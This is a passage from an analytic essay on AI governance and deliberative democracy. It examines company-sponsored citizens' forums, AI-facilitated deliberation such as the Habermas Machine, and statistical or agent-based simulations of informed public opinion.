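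Organizers might leave out a ban because they expect few people to support it, but support can change a great deal once people deliberate. In four days, closing the Bloomfield Track went from most jurors' last choice to most jurors' first. If the organizers had dropped closure as a fringe view, the jury could not have reached its verdict. Restrictions on AI already have considerable support in the United States. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

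### How much the wording matters

Two of the 2023 proposals about romance suggest how far wording can shift a result. The first was that informed users should be able to use chatbots "in any way they like, including romantic relationships". The second was that users should be free to interact in any way they desire within legal bounds, whether or not they are informed. Someone who accepts the second has little reason to reject the first, which requires more disclosure. But in Brazil, 63.7 per cent favoured the second after deliberating and only 37.7 per cent favoured the first. The words "within legal bounds" may have reassured some people, and the word "romantic" probably put others off.

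Deliberation seems to have made people less sensitive to the difference between the two proposals. The gap shrank from 24 points to 10 in Germany, from 20 to 10 in Spain and from 9 to 5 in the United States, but only from 28 to 26 in Brazil. If this pattern holds for other questions, a weekend of discussion partly protects against a slanted questionnaire, but not against one that leaves a question out.

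The forum also left a conflict unresolved. In Brazil, 78.2 per cent wanted companies to train chatbots to avoid romance, and 63.7 per cent wanted users to be free to interact as they liked, so at least 41.9 per cent must have favoured both. These people may think a company should discourage romance while the law permits it. But a company that had to choose between the two rules could cite these results in support of either.

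Members can't easily fix an agenda themselves, because a person notices a missing option only if she knows the subject well. After the glasses forum, 13.4 per cent of participants could say what kind of data large language models use, hardly more than before. More than half had prepared with a chatbot that contained only the organizers' briefing materials and declined unrelated questions. This presumably kept the chatbot accurate, but participants could not have used it to learn about anything the briefing had left out.

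Companies could close much of this gap at little expense. They could let each small group add a proposal of its own, or have an outside body write a share of the questions. They could also give a randomly chosen half of the groups a proposal that the product not be sold, to test whether including it changes support for the other rules. With 319 participants, such a test would detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. Some of the gap would remain for any panel, because philosophers suppose that an idealized citizen can consider every alternative to a principle, whereas participants who meet for a weekend have to work from a list, and somebody has to decide what to leave off it.

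### Safeguards and interests

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has substantial safeguards against sponsors steering the results, including control groups, experts who disagree with one another and an established method. Its *People Shaping AI* says that academics and civil society groups vetted the briefings for the Industry-Wide Forum, among them the Center for Democracy and Technology and researchers at two Indian institutions. Having six companies instead of one should also make it harder for any of them to tailor the agenda to its own product. The organizers promised before the event to publish the findings, so the companies could not quietly withhold an unfavorable result.

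They also have reasonable grounds for working with companies. The CDDRL summary warns that firms may otherwise overlook ordinary people's ethical concerns for the sake of competition and profit. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence AI, argues in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that companies are already deploying agents and so are making these decisions anyway. A panel with a limited agenda may well be better than no panel.

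The sponsors still had interests in the outcome, and the organizers stated them openly. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the forum would "improve product market fit" and help build trust and legitimacy with users. The first aim gives a company a reason to keep the questionnaire accurate, because it can learn what customers want from an honest survey. The second is more troublesome, because a well-run panel could conclude that users should not trust AI agents, which would work against that aim.

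The vetting was not fully independent either. The Collective Intelligence Project advised the group of companies, joined the forum as a partner and then helped to vet its briefings. Nothing suggests that it vetted them badly, but an outside auditor would normally have no part in the project it audits. The report on the glasses forum says that a "distinguished advisory committee" vetted the materials, but not who sat on the committee, who wrote the materials or who paid for the event. Participants also considered whether to share their data with AI developers, but the report gives their answers only broken down by urban and rural residence. These omissions would be easy to correct, and doing so would let outsiders judge the safeguards.

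In all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, more participants thought after deliberating that AI had a positive impact on their lives. The increases ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. They could reflect the sponsor's influence, especially since balanced evidence made the Scottish jurors more sceptical of wind power, but they are weak evidence of it. Support also rose in a Deliberative Poll with no apparent company sponsor, on the use of AI to allocate refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, including Fishkin and Siu, ran that poll with a control group, and CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page summarizes it. Participants in 2023 also learned about AI's flaws, and the share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose from 57.3 to 69.0 per cent. However, the Lab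 was involved in all of these polls, and a different team might get a different result.

Sponsors also decide what to do with the results. A Meta vice president says that the forums help inform how the company innovates, but neither Meta's summary of the Industry-Wide Forum nor the Lab's commits any company to adopt a finding or explain why it rejected one. The Hoover Institution reports that in December 2025 the Lab co-hosted a symposium on public attitudes to AI with representatives of Meta and Cohere and two members of Congress. This gives the results a wider audience, but that audience is not obliged to act on them either.

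The Living Library, a website on innovation in governance, describes a paper by Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr on deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. The paper examines each project's purpose, remit and outcome, which are the right things to examine because the participants control none of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up an organization to coordinate safety testing, which they will fund themselves and have modelled on the American securities industry's self-regulator. Austin objects that the securities self-regulator works only because a government agency oversees it, and the AI organization would have no such overseer. This criticism also applies to the forums that AI companies commission. Austin holds that legitimate governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The forums do fairly well on representativeness,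 unevenly on transparency and poorly on accountability, since no one outside the companies can require the companies to respond.

### Panels with other sponsors

A month before the two forums of November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used the same method without a company's product on the agenda. The Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop or use such systems. The 2023 chatbot proposals included no such legal duties. The Lab convened both polls, so the difference in scope probably comes more from the source of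 the agenda, which here was a law. The Colorado group was too small to support strong conclusions about the state, because a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Students at three American high schools organized a much smaller event, a one-day online poll for teachers on the Lab's platform. Its announced topics included whether schools should ban AI outright from their Wi-Fi. The students had no product to sell, so they had nothing to lose by including that option.

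The teachers' timetable is also one of the few that show how much time panel members get. It allowed two and a half hours in small groups and an hour and a half with experts. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, note that online polls save so much on travel and venues that organizers can hold a focused two-hour session. Company forums take longer, but they also cover more. If the groups in the 2023 forum talked for eight hours over the weekend, which is a generous guess, they had less than 13 minutes for each of the 38 proposals, or little more than a minute per person in a group of ten.

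New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, met over three weekends in 2026 to consider how their local government should use AI. They put in more than 1,000 hours in total, or roughly 25 hours each. That is far more time per person than in the 2023 forum, although its 1,545 participants would have put in six times as many hours in total even at four hours each. The residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. They also discussed the environmental footprint of data centres, a burden that falls largely on people who are not using the service.

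A public sponsor may not be neutral either. Snohomish County asked how its government should use AI, which assumes that it should. The organizers of the Belgian government's panel on AI changed the line-up of experts when they thought members had become too critical. A government that wants to attract technology companies can have as strong an interest in the answer as the companies do. But voters, including the members of a county assembly, can vote against officials who ignore them, while users of a chatbot can only stop using it.

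### An assembly that answers to neither

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist who studies citizens' assemblies, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose removing both kinds of sponsor. The essay appeared eleven days after the head of Anthropic called for slower progress in AI and the head of OpenAI agreed. Landemore and Tang think the companies still cannot simply slow down, because each company and government fears its rivals will carry on.

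They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the hare. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 3 to a company, racing ahead is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while someone else races is worth 0. The company will slow down only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all the others will too. If it has four rivals and each is 90 per cent likely to slow down, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will is just under 66 per cent, so the company races, although all five would do better if they all slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, it would race even if it were certain that the others would not.

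On this view, the companies lack assurance, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see inside their systems. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company or a foreign government has little reason to believe them. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments.

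Independence of this kind would deal with most of the faults in the company forums. The assembly could ask whether companies should build a system at all, and how fast. It would not need to fit a product to a market or persuade users to trust it. A Chinese official might take the assembly's conclusions seriously, which is hard to imagine if the panel had been convened by six companies, most of them American.

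Somebody would still have to pay for the assembly, draft its agenda and choose its experts, and a foundation that did so would have views of its own. The members would also depend on the companies for facts. Only someone with access to a company's systems can tell whether it is keeping to an agreed pace, so the assembly would have to rely on evaluators with that access, and it would not be credible unless they were. Independence would not make the questions more familiar to the members or give them more time to study. Lafont's objection would apply on a much larger scale, since billions of people would have to trust a few hundred or a few thousand whose reasoning they had not followed. A random sample of 1,000 people from a world of eight billion would more likely than not include nobody from a given country of four million.

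Independence could also reduce the assembly's influence. Meta can change its glasses the week after a forum reports, and Snohomish County can rewrite its own rules. If an assembly answers to no company or government, nobody is obliged to listen to it. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to embed citizen deliberation in international AI governance, for instance through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. That would give citizens a regular audience of governments, but it would also give those governments a say in what the citizens discuss.

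## Facilitation: human moderators and the Habermas Machine

Even an assembly independent of companies and governments would need someone to run its discussions. The facilitator, or moderator, of a small group decides who speaks next, when to move on and how to sum up what people have said, so she can influence the result even if the agenda is fair and the evidence balanced. In the 2020s researchers began to give parts of this job to AI. They named the best-known system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, whose account of fair argument is also a good standard for judging human and AI facilitators.

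### Habermas's rules of discourse

Habermas idealizes the conversation, while most philosophers idealize the person. *Beyond Our Behavior* (2020), a paper on data protection, contrasts Habermas's approach with Immanuel Kant's. Kant asks which rule a single person could will for everyone without contradicting herself, while Habermas asks which norms a community would agree on after a special kind of conversation, which he calls discourse. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve of it as a participant in discourse.

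Habermas adapted the rules of discourse from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

- Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any claim, make any claim, and express her attitudes, wishes and needs.
- Nobody may use pressure to keep others from exercising these rights.

If people follow these rules, nothing should sway them except what Habermas calls the "unforced force of the better argument". He accepts that real discussions only approximate the rules, but he thinks that anyone who argues seriously already relies on them. For example, a chairwoman would contradict herself if she sent the objectors home and then announced that her committee had convinced everybody.

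Ideal discourse requires no superhuman powers, so a mini-public comes much closer to it than to Firth's omniscient observer. A mini-public still differs in kind from the ideal, which includes everyone affected and continues until nobody has a further objection. A facilitator can do much to enforce the rules of discussion, if necessary by interrupting people who talk too much. Protecting people from pressure by letting one person silence the rest is slightly odd, but without a facilitator the loudest member often has that power anyway. She cannot ensure that the better argument wins, because she would first have to decide which argument is better.

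### When the moderator takes a side

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested what happens when a moderator takes a side. In autumn 2007 they ran an experiment on 107 students in an introductory politics course at Yale, who did not know they were being studied. The students had to choose the course's writing and exam requirements, and the majority vote was binding. The researchers randomly divided them into 24 groups, which discussed each choice for 15 minutes before a secret ballot. Graduate students moderated and were randomly assigned either to stay neutral or to read out three short statements in favour of one option, at the start, halfway through and at the end. Those who took a side could otherwise influence the group only by nodding or shaking their heads.

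In groups with a neutral moderator, 83 per cent of the students voted for three short papers and the rest for one short paper and one long one. Support for the option with the long paper was 20.5 points higher where the moderator had argued for it. With neutral moderators, 93.9 per cent of students wanted a midterm as well as a final exam. This share was 19.8 points lower where the moderator had argued for a single cumulative exam. Moderators who argued for the popular option had less effect, since most students already supported it.

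These are large effects for three short speeches, but the significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. Spada and Vreeland treated the 107 votes as independent, although students in the same group had the same moderator and had just talked to each other for a quarter of an hour. In the first discussion, only about seven to nine groups had each type of moderator, so one or two persuasive students could have changed the result noticeably.

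The moderators also gave reasons. Those who favoured the long paper pointed out that students could use the short one as a draft for it. This is a relevant argument, and Habermas's rules allow anyone to make one. The experiment cannot separate the argument's influence from that of the moderator's standing. But the arrangement was clearly unfair, because the moderator spoke first and last, nobody had the same opportunity to argue the other side, and the students were not warned that she would take a side.

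Facilitators of citizens' juries and Deliberative Polls are instructed to stay neutral, so the experiment shows how much a breach could matter but not how often breaches occur. Breaches do occur elsewhere. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, Spada watched moderators of the participatory budget council shout at participants and warn that those who criticized the city government would get no money for their projects. Spada and Vreeland suggest that even well-meaning moderators may have an effect, because professionals trained in conflict resolution may prefer harmony and so contribute to the low polarization in Deliberative Polls.

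In some of the Yale groups, everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. This rule seems to have helped the minority. It raised the vote for the less popular writing option by 17 points whatever the moderator said, but had no clear effect on the exam vote. Spada and Vreeland also advise organizers to warn participants about moderators' influence, to ask moderators for their own opinions beforehand, and to pair moderators who disagree.

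### How the Habermas Machine works

Another option is to replace the moderator with software that treats every group alike. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind to do one part of the moderator's job, writing a statement that a whole group can endorse. It works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes terms to all of them. The participants never talk to one another. If five people are considering whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16, the process runs as follows.

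1. Each person has five minutes to write down her opinion in private. The average length in the experiments was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from the five opinions. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier groups rated highly.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, given what she wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks one statement. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
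5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the participants rank again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the best revision.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. Suppose five members rank three statements, one that would lower the voting age, one that would keep it at 18, and a compromise that would lower it for local elections only. Two members rank them in the order lower, compromise, keep. Two others rank them keep, compromise, lower. The fifth ranks them compromise, lower, keep. Only one person puts the compromise first, but it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so it wins.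 If no statement beats all the others, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory. The rule also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine in a series of experiments that, including the collection of training data, involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions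 fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were participants with some training, not professional facilitators, and they only wrote statements. The experiment therefore shows that the machine drafts statements better than motivated amateurs, but not that it can replace a person who leads a discussion.

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 points (80 minus 20) and a three-to-two split scores 20, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. Across three sets of groups with 1,692 participants, agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

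In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that the statement matters, not just exposure to other views. But the comparison group also wrote no critiques, so its lower effort on each question could explain the result. An exploratory analysis makes that explanation less likely, because opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, and those rounds had no critiques either.

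To measure how much weight a statement gave to the minority, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and calculated where it lay between full agreement and full disagreement with the proposal. Minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average, and the weight given to their opinions rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 after the critiques. The method is rough, since a text's position on this scale accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in people's own ratings. But people's opinions moved towards the majority on balance. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

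Most participants came from an online platform, but 200 formed a representative sample of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. This sample met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and considered nine questions without expert testimony. Agreement within groups rose in this sample too. On five of the questions, participants across the groups also tended to shift their views in the same direction.

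| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts was marginal, and opinion on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues see the common direction as a sign that people were finding a shared perspective. A slant in the machine's statements could have had the same effect, but the researchers found no significant link between slanted statements and changes of opinion (p = 0.15).

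### How far the machine follows the rules

The machine does well on freedom from pressure. Nobody can interrupt, nobody has to speak in front of strangers, and a member who disagrees with the other four can write as much as they do. It also does fairly well on the right to take part, since people can join from home. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the group will not represent the public on questions about AI.

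The Habermas Machine implements the right to question any claim less well. Participants can criticize the group's statement but not one another's opinions, and nobody has to answer. One person may write that most 16-year-olds pay tax and another that hardly any do. In a discussion, each could ask the other for evidence. The machine may report only that members disagree about how much young people contribute, and both can endorse that without learning who is right. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not check facts and may produce an ill-informed statement from ill-informed opinions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. The representative sample had no such preparation, although evidence changed opinion most in the Scottish wind farm juries. Organizers could easily add briefings and a discussion, so these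 gaps are a matter of degree.

It is hardest to tell whether the better argument prevailed. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiments cannot distinguish people who reasoned their way to common ground from people who found a wording acceptable. The participants' own reports support this doubt. They said their view had not changed on 60.3 per cent of rounds, yet on 66.6 per cent they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. So on at least 26.9 per cent of rounds, people preferred the group statement even though they said their view had not changed. The machine may have put their view better than they could, or the statement may have been vague enough to suit everybody.

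Researchers could show some groups a statement with its reasons removed. If opinions in those groups converged as much as in groups that saw the reasons, the reasons would not explain the convergence.

A system that weights opinions by how many people hold them also doesn't weigh the arguments behind them. If one member of five points out that a proposal is illegal, her objection should settle the matter, but the system would count it as a fifth of the group's view. Her critique might persuade the others if they saw it, but they see only the revised statement. A human facilitator would be expected to ask the group to consider the point.

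Some critics think the machine has the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never asked people to organize deliberation around reaching consensus, so a system that optimizes for consensus may conflict with the theory it is named after. In response to a similar worry, Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of the discussion, including its disagreements, without sharing every view in it. This is a reasonable defence of the machine as a drafting tool, but it weakens the case for treating endorsement as evidence of what people would accept after weighing the arguments.

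### AI facilitators in live discussions

The Habermas Machine used language models that are old by the standards of late 2026, and current models could presumably draft better statements. Several later teams have instead put AI facilitators into live text discussions, where participants answer one another. Some also used tasks with a correct answer, which lets researchers check whether the facts that should decide a question actually decide it.

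*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member held different facts, so the group could find the answer only by sharing them. An AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But neither AI nor human facilitators significantly improved the final choice.

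A newer system did better on a similar task. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates. The AI facilitator, which did not know the right answer, summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to be settling too soon. Fifteen of 46 groups chose correctly without the facilitator, compared with 26 of 46 when it wrote to the whole group and 26 of 46 when it wrote to members privately. Groups shared significantly more of the privately held facts about the best candidate only when the facilitator addressed everyone. Part of the gain may also come from greater agreement, because groups with a facilitator were much more often unanimous, and a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate.

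AI facilitators can also steer a group, as the moderators at Yale did. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide $7,200 of real money among charities, for five minutes at a time. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points without being told to favour any. This figure is the largest from an exploratory analysis of nine charities, so chance may have inflated it. More worryingly, participants preferred AI facilitators to none, mainly because they found the discussions more inclusive, even though participation was no more equal. They also trusted the process more under the same conditions where the facilitators influenced the result. Organizers therefore cannot treat participants' satisfaction as evidence that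 a facilitator was fair.

### The dispute over AI mediation

Advocates of AI mediation mostly appeal to scale. Fishkin has argued that it is hard to combine mass participation, political equality and serious deliberation, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) presents systems like the Habermas Machine as a way to ease this conflict. The machine writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes to write one for five people and could not do it for a thousand. The machine's designers can also inspect the voting rule and change it, for instance to give minorities more weight. But Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five, and a statement that a thousand people can endorse may say very little. If every group uses the same system, any bias it has also affects all of them, while the biases of many human moderators may partly cancel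 out.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object that the idea of democracy behind much of this research idealizes citizens as detached individuals who set aside their interests and reason together about the public good. On their view, people work out what they want as members of groups such as churches, parties and social movements, which compete for power. The losers accept defeat because they expect to bargain again and may win next time. A randomly selected group that meets only once doesn't give them that chance.

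Farrell and Han's example is the American system for matching donated kidneys with patients. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate over a new formula at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families. They argued for a decade before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept, and Farrell and Han think the long conflict made them a community capable of reaching it. Advocates of AI mediation have cited the same case to show that public consultation works but takes far too long.

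Both sides are partly right. Patients had to live with the old formula while the argument went on. But five minutes of private writing can record only what a person already thinks. A patient who has never met others in her position may blame bad luck for a long wait that the formula caused. She might discover this by organizing with other patients, but she could not learn it from the machine.

One reply is that the machine need not replace politics. Tessler and colleagues want it to be part of a larger process, and Farrell and Han themselves suggest that it might help groups with competing interests find a common purpose. A second reply is that an idealized discussion is supposed to exclude power. A lobby's strength is not a reason to accept its proposal, so a panel without lobbies may still be a good model of idealized citizens even if it is a poor model of democracy.

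However, power remains in the process even when the conversation excludes it. The critic Palomo Hernández, whose argument *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports, holds that the training data, the optimization target and the voting rule all embody a view of what deliberation is for, and somebody has to choose them. Participants may also behave differently when something is at stake. No policy depended on the experiments, so they had little reason to misrepresent their opinions. If the statement set a tax, an organized group could submit exaggerated opinions to shift the compromise in its favor.

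A newer design takes up Farrell and Han's concern with people who lose a decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi et al., 2026) presents an AI interviewer that asks people about their lives and their views on policy. Others can then explore a map of opinions and hear the interviewees describe their experiences in their own voices. One member of the team had also helped lead the work on the Habermas Machine. In an experiment with 181 people, all of whom saw decisions go against their preferences, those who used the map found the process more legitimate and understood others better. They were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed. The decisions had no real consequences, so the experiment cannot show whether people would accept losing a decision that affected them.

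## Simulated informed citizens: statistical models and AI agents

Facilitation software such as the Habermas Machine still needs people to write down their views and read other people's. Since the 1990s, political scientists have used surveys and statistics to estimate what members of the public would think if they knew more, without anyone having to learn or discuss anything. In 2026, researchers tested a related method in which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. If either method worked well enough, a sponsor could find out what informed citizens would conclude without convening a panel.

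### How to compute an informed opinion

The statistical method came out of an argument about whether ignorance matters in elections. Some political scientists held that voters get by on shortcuts. One of them, Popkin, thought that when President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without taking off the husk, he gave Mexican American voters an easy test of whether a candidate could relate to them. Larry Bartels replies in *How smart is the American voter?* that nobody knows whether the test was reliable. In *Uninformed votes* (1996), he had instead estimated how people would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been "fully informed". Scott Althaus applied the method to policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003).

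The researcher needs to know each respondent's opinion, her social traits and how much she knows about politics. Althaus's traits include age, income, education, race, religion, party and region. His measure of knowledge is a quiz on matters such as who holds which office and which party controls Congress, while Bartels used the interviewer's rating of how well informed the respondent seemed. With a single trait, the model is

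Pr(support) = F(a + bx + ck + dxk)

where x is the trait, k is knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and F is a function that turns any number into a probability. A real model has a separate b and d for each trait. The last term, the interaction, allows knowledge to affect different people differently, so that it might make farmers more favourable to a policy and city-dwellers less. After finding the values of a, b, c and d that fit the survey best, the researcher sets k to 1 for everyone, leaves the traits alone and calculates a new probability for each respondent:

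p* = F(a + c + (b + d)x)

The average of these probabilities is the simulated opinion of an informed public.

Suppose the question is whether an AI system should have to ask for approval before spending a user's money, and the public has two equally large groups.

| | Uninformed share | Support among the uninformed | Support among the informed | Observed support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
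| Group A | 80% | 30% | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| Group B | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole public | 60% | | | 43% | 55% |

Observed support in group A is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 per cent, so an ordinary poll of the whole public finds 43 per cent support. The simulation gives 55 per cent, a majority. If x is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and we leave out F for simplicity, then a = 0.5, b = −0.2, c = 0 and d = 0.3, so the entire rise comes from the interaction coefficient, d.

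A pollster who ignored uninformed people would get 52.5 per cent, because three quarters of the informed people belong to group B. The simulation still counts group A as half the public. This feature appeals to the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposes in *The case for modelled democracy* (2022) that everyone should vote and that a model of this kind should then adjust the result. One objection to giving educated people extra votes is that they may share biases that come from being wealthy or white. Under modelled democracy, everyone keeps their vote and each group counts in proportion to its share of the public.

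### How much knowledge seems to matter

Bartels found that the average voter's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed from the simulated one by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have done with fully informed voters. In Althaus's results, as Ahlstrom-Vij reports them, the average shift was also larger for individuals (12.8 points) than for the public as a whole (6.5 points). Simulated opinion was more dovish on foreign policy and less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on moral questions and the limits of government.

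The method can also simulate a referendum. Ahlstrom-Vij used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people in the United Kingdom, which included six questions about politics, to estimate how they would have voted on membership of the European Union if they had answered all six correctly. Support for remaining rose from 49.4 to 54.5 per cent. In the real referendum it was 48.1 per cent.

"Fully informed" therefore means something much less demanding here than in moral philosophy. Althaus follows a tradition that equates people's interests with their fully informed preferences, and one version of it includes what people would know "if they had a chance to live out the consequences of each choice". A civics quiz doesn't test that knowledge, and Sobel and Rosati doubted that anyone could acquire it. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that simulated citizens are not flawless, but argues that someone who can name several foreign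 leaders probably knows a great deal else about politics. That is plausible for a general election but less so for a rule about AI spending, since a person can name every cabinet member and know nothing about how AI systems fail. The model also derives its informed opinions from existing respondents, so if none of them understands a technology, perhaps because nobody has built it yet, setting k to 1 adds nothing relevant to the question.

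### Whether the newly informed would agree with the already informed

The researcher compares informed and uninformed people in these surveys who share the same traits. Nobody is taught anything, so the researcher has to assume that the uninformed would think like the informed if they knew as much. But people who follow politics closely may differ from their neighbours in temperament, which may also shape their opinions. Knowledge can also come after opinion. A woman in group A who lost money to a carelessly built AI system may support the approval rule for that reason and then read a lot about it.

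A small change to the example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the informed fifth of group A supported the rule at 50 per cent before they learned anything, and learning raised their support by 10 points, to 60 per cent. If learning has the same effect on the other four fifths, their support rises from 30 to 40 per cent. Support is then 44 per cent in group A and 47 per cent in the whole public. The survey data are the same as in the first version, so the model still produces 55 per cent and the wrong winner.

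Adding traits to the model lets the researcher compare people who are more alike, but Ahlstrom-Vij explains that a model can include too many. A model with no traits would give everyone the same average effect, while one that also held people's attitudes constant would leave nothing for knowledge to change. Authoritarian dispositions, for example, predict political opinions very well, but Ahlstrom-Vij would leave them out because knowledge acquired early in life may affect whether they develop. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes the result depend on a judgment about which parts of a person would stay the same if she became better informed. Philosophers who want an idealized citizen to remain recognizably the same person face the same question, and they cannot answer it by running a regression.

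Adding traits also leaves fewer informed respondents in each group. In a survey of 1,000, only 100 respondents would be informed members of group A, and their views would have to represent all 500 members. The margin of error on the simulated 55 per cent would be nearly 6 points, compared with about 3 for the raw poll, so the researcher could not be confident of a majority even if the assumption held. With twenty traits instead of one, some kinds of informed people may hardly appear in the survey.

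### Checking the simulation against a Deliberative Poll

A Deliberative Poll can test the assumption because its participants actually learn something. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both methods to the same respondents, so differences between the results could not come from differences in who took part. Both methods indicated that knowledge strongly affects individual opinions across a range of prominent issues. In both, much of this effect cancelled out in the total, but large shifts remained on a significant minority of issues. Sturgis concluded that the broad similarity of the estimates gives some support to each method.

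The support is limited, because if both methods find small overall shifts on most issues, they will agree on most issues even if one of them is wrong about who would change her mind. In the worked example, a Deliberative Poll could also finish at 55 per cent if group A stayed at 36 and group B rose from 50 to 74. The totals would match, although the model had predicted that group A would move and group B would not. A harder test would be to check whether the people the model predicts will move are the ones who do.

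Disagreement between the simulation and the Deliberative Poll is no easier to interpret. Suppose the simulation gives 55 per cent and the poll ends at 47. The simulation may be wrong because informed people already differed from others before they became informed. Or the poll may be wrong. Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, objects that being informed involves habits of thought and background knowledge that take more than a couple of days to acquire. The briefing may also have covered different facts from the quiz, or the discussion may have persuaded people in ways that had little to do with facts. At least one figure must differ from what a fully informed public would think, but nobody can tell which without observing people's full-consideration attitudes. Luskin and colleagues call these attitudes "close kin" to the opinions that Bartels and Althaus simulate.

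The two methods have different weaknesses, so it is worth using both. A biased briefing would not affect the simulation, and the temperament of people who follow the news should have little effect on how a random sample's opinions change over a weekend. For this reason, an earlier thesis, *Political attitudes* (Sturgis, 2002), combined Deliberative Poll data with regression to get closer to the causal effect of information than a survey alone allows.

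### Agents that deliberate on people's behalf

Unlike a regression, which produces only a percentage, AI agents can at least produce arguments. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a November 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested agents that interview a person and then represent her in a discussion with other agents. The researchers hope such agents could let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for.

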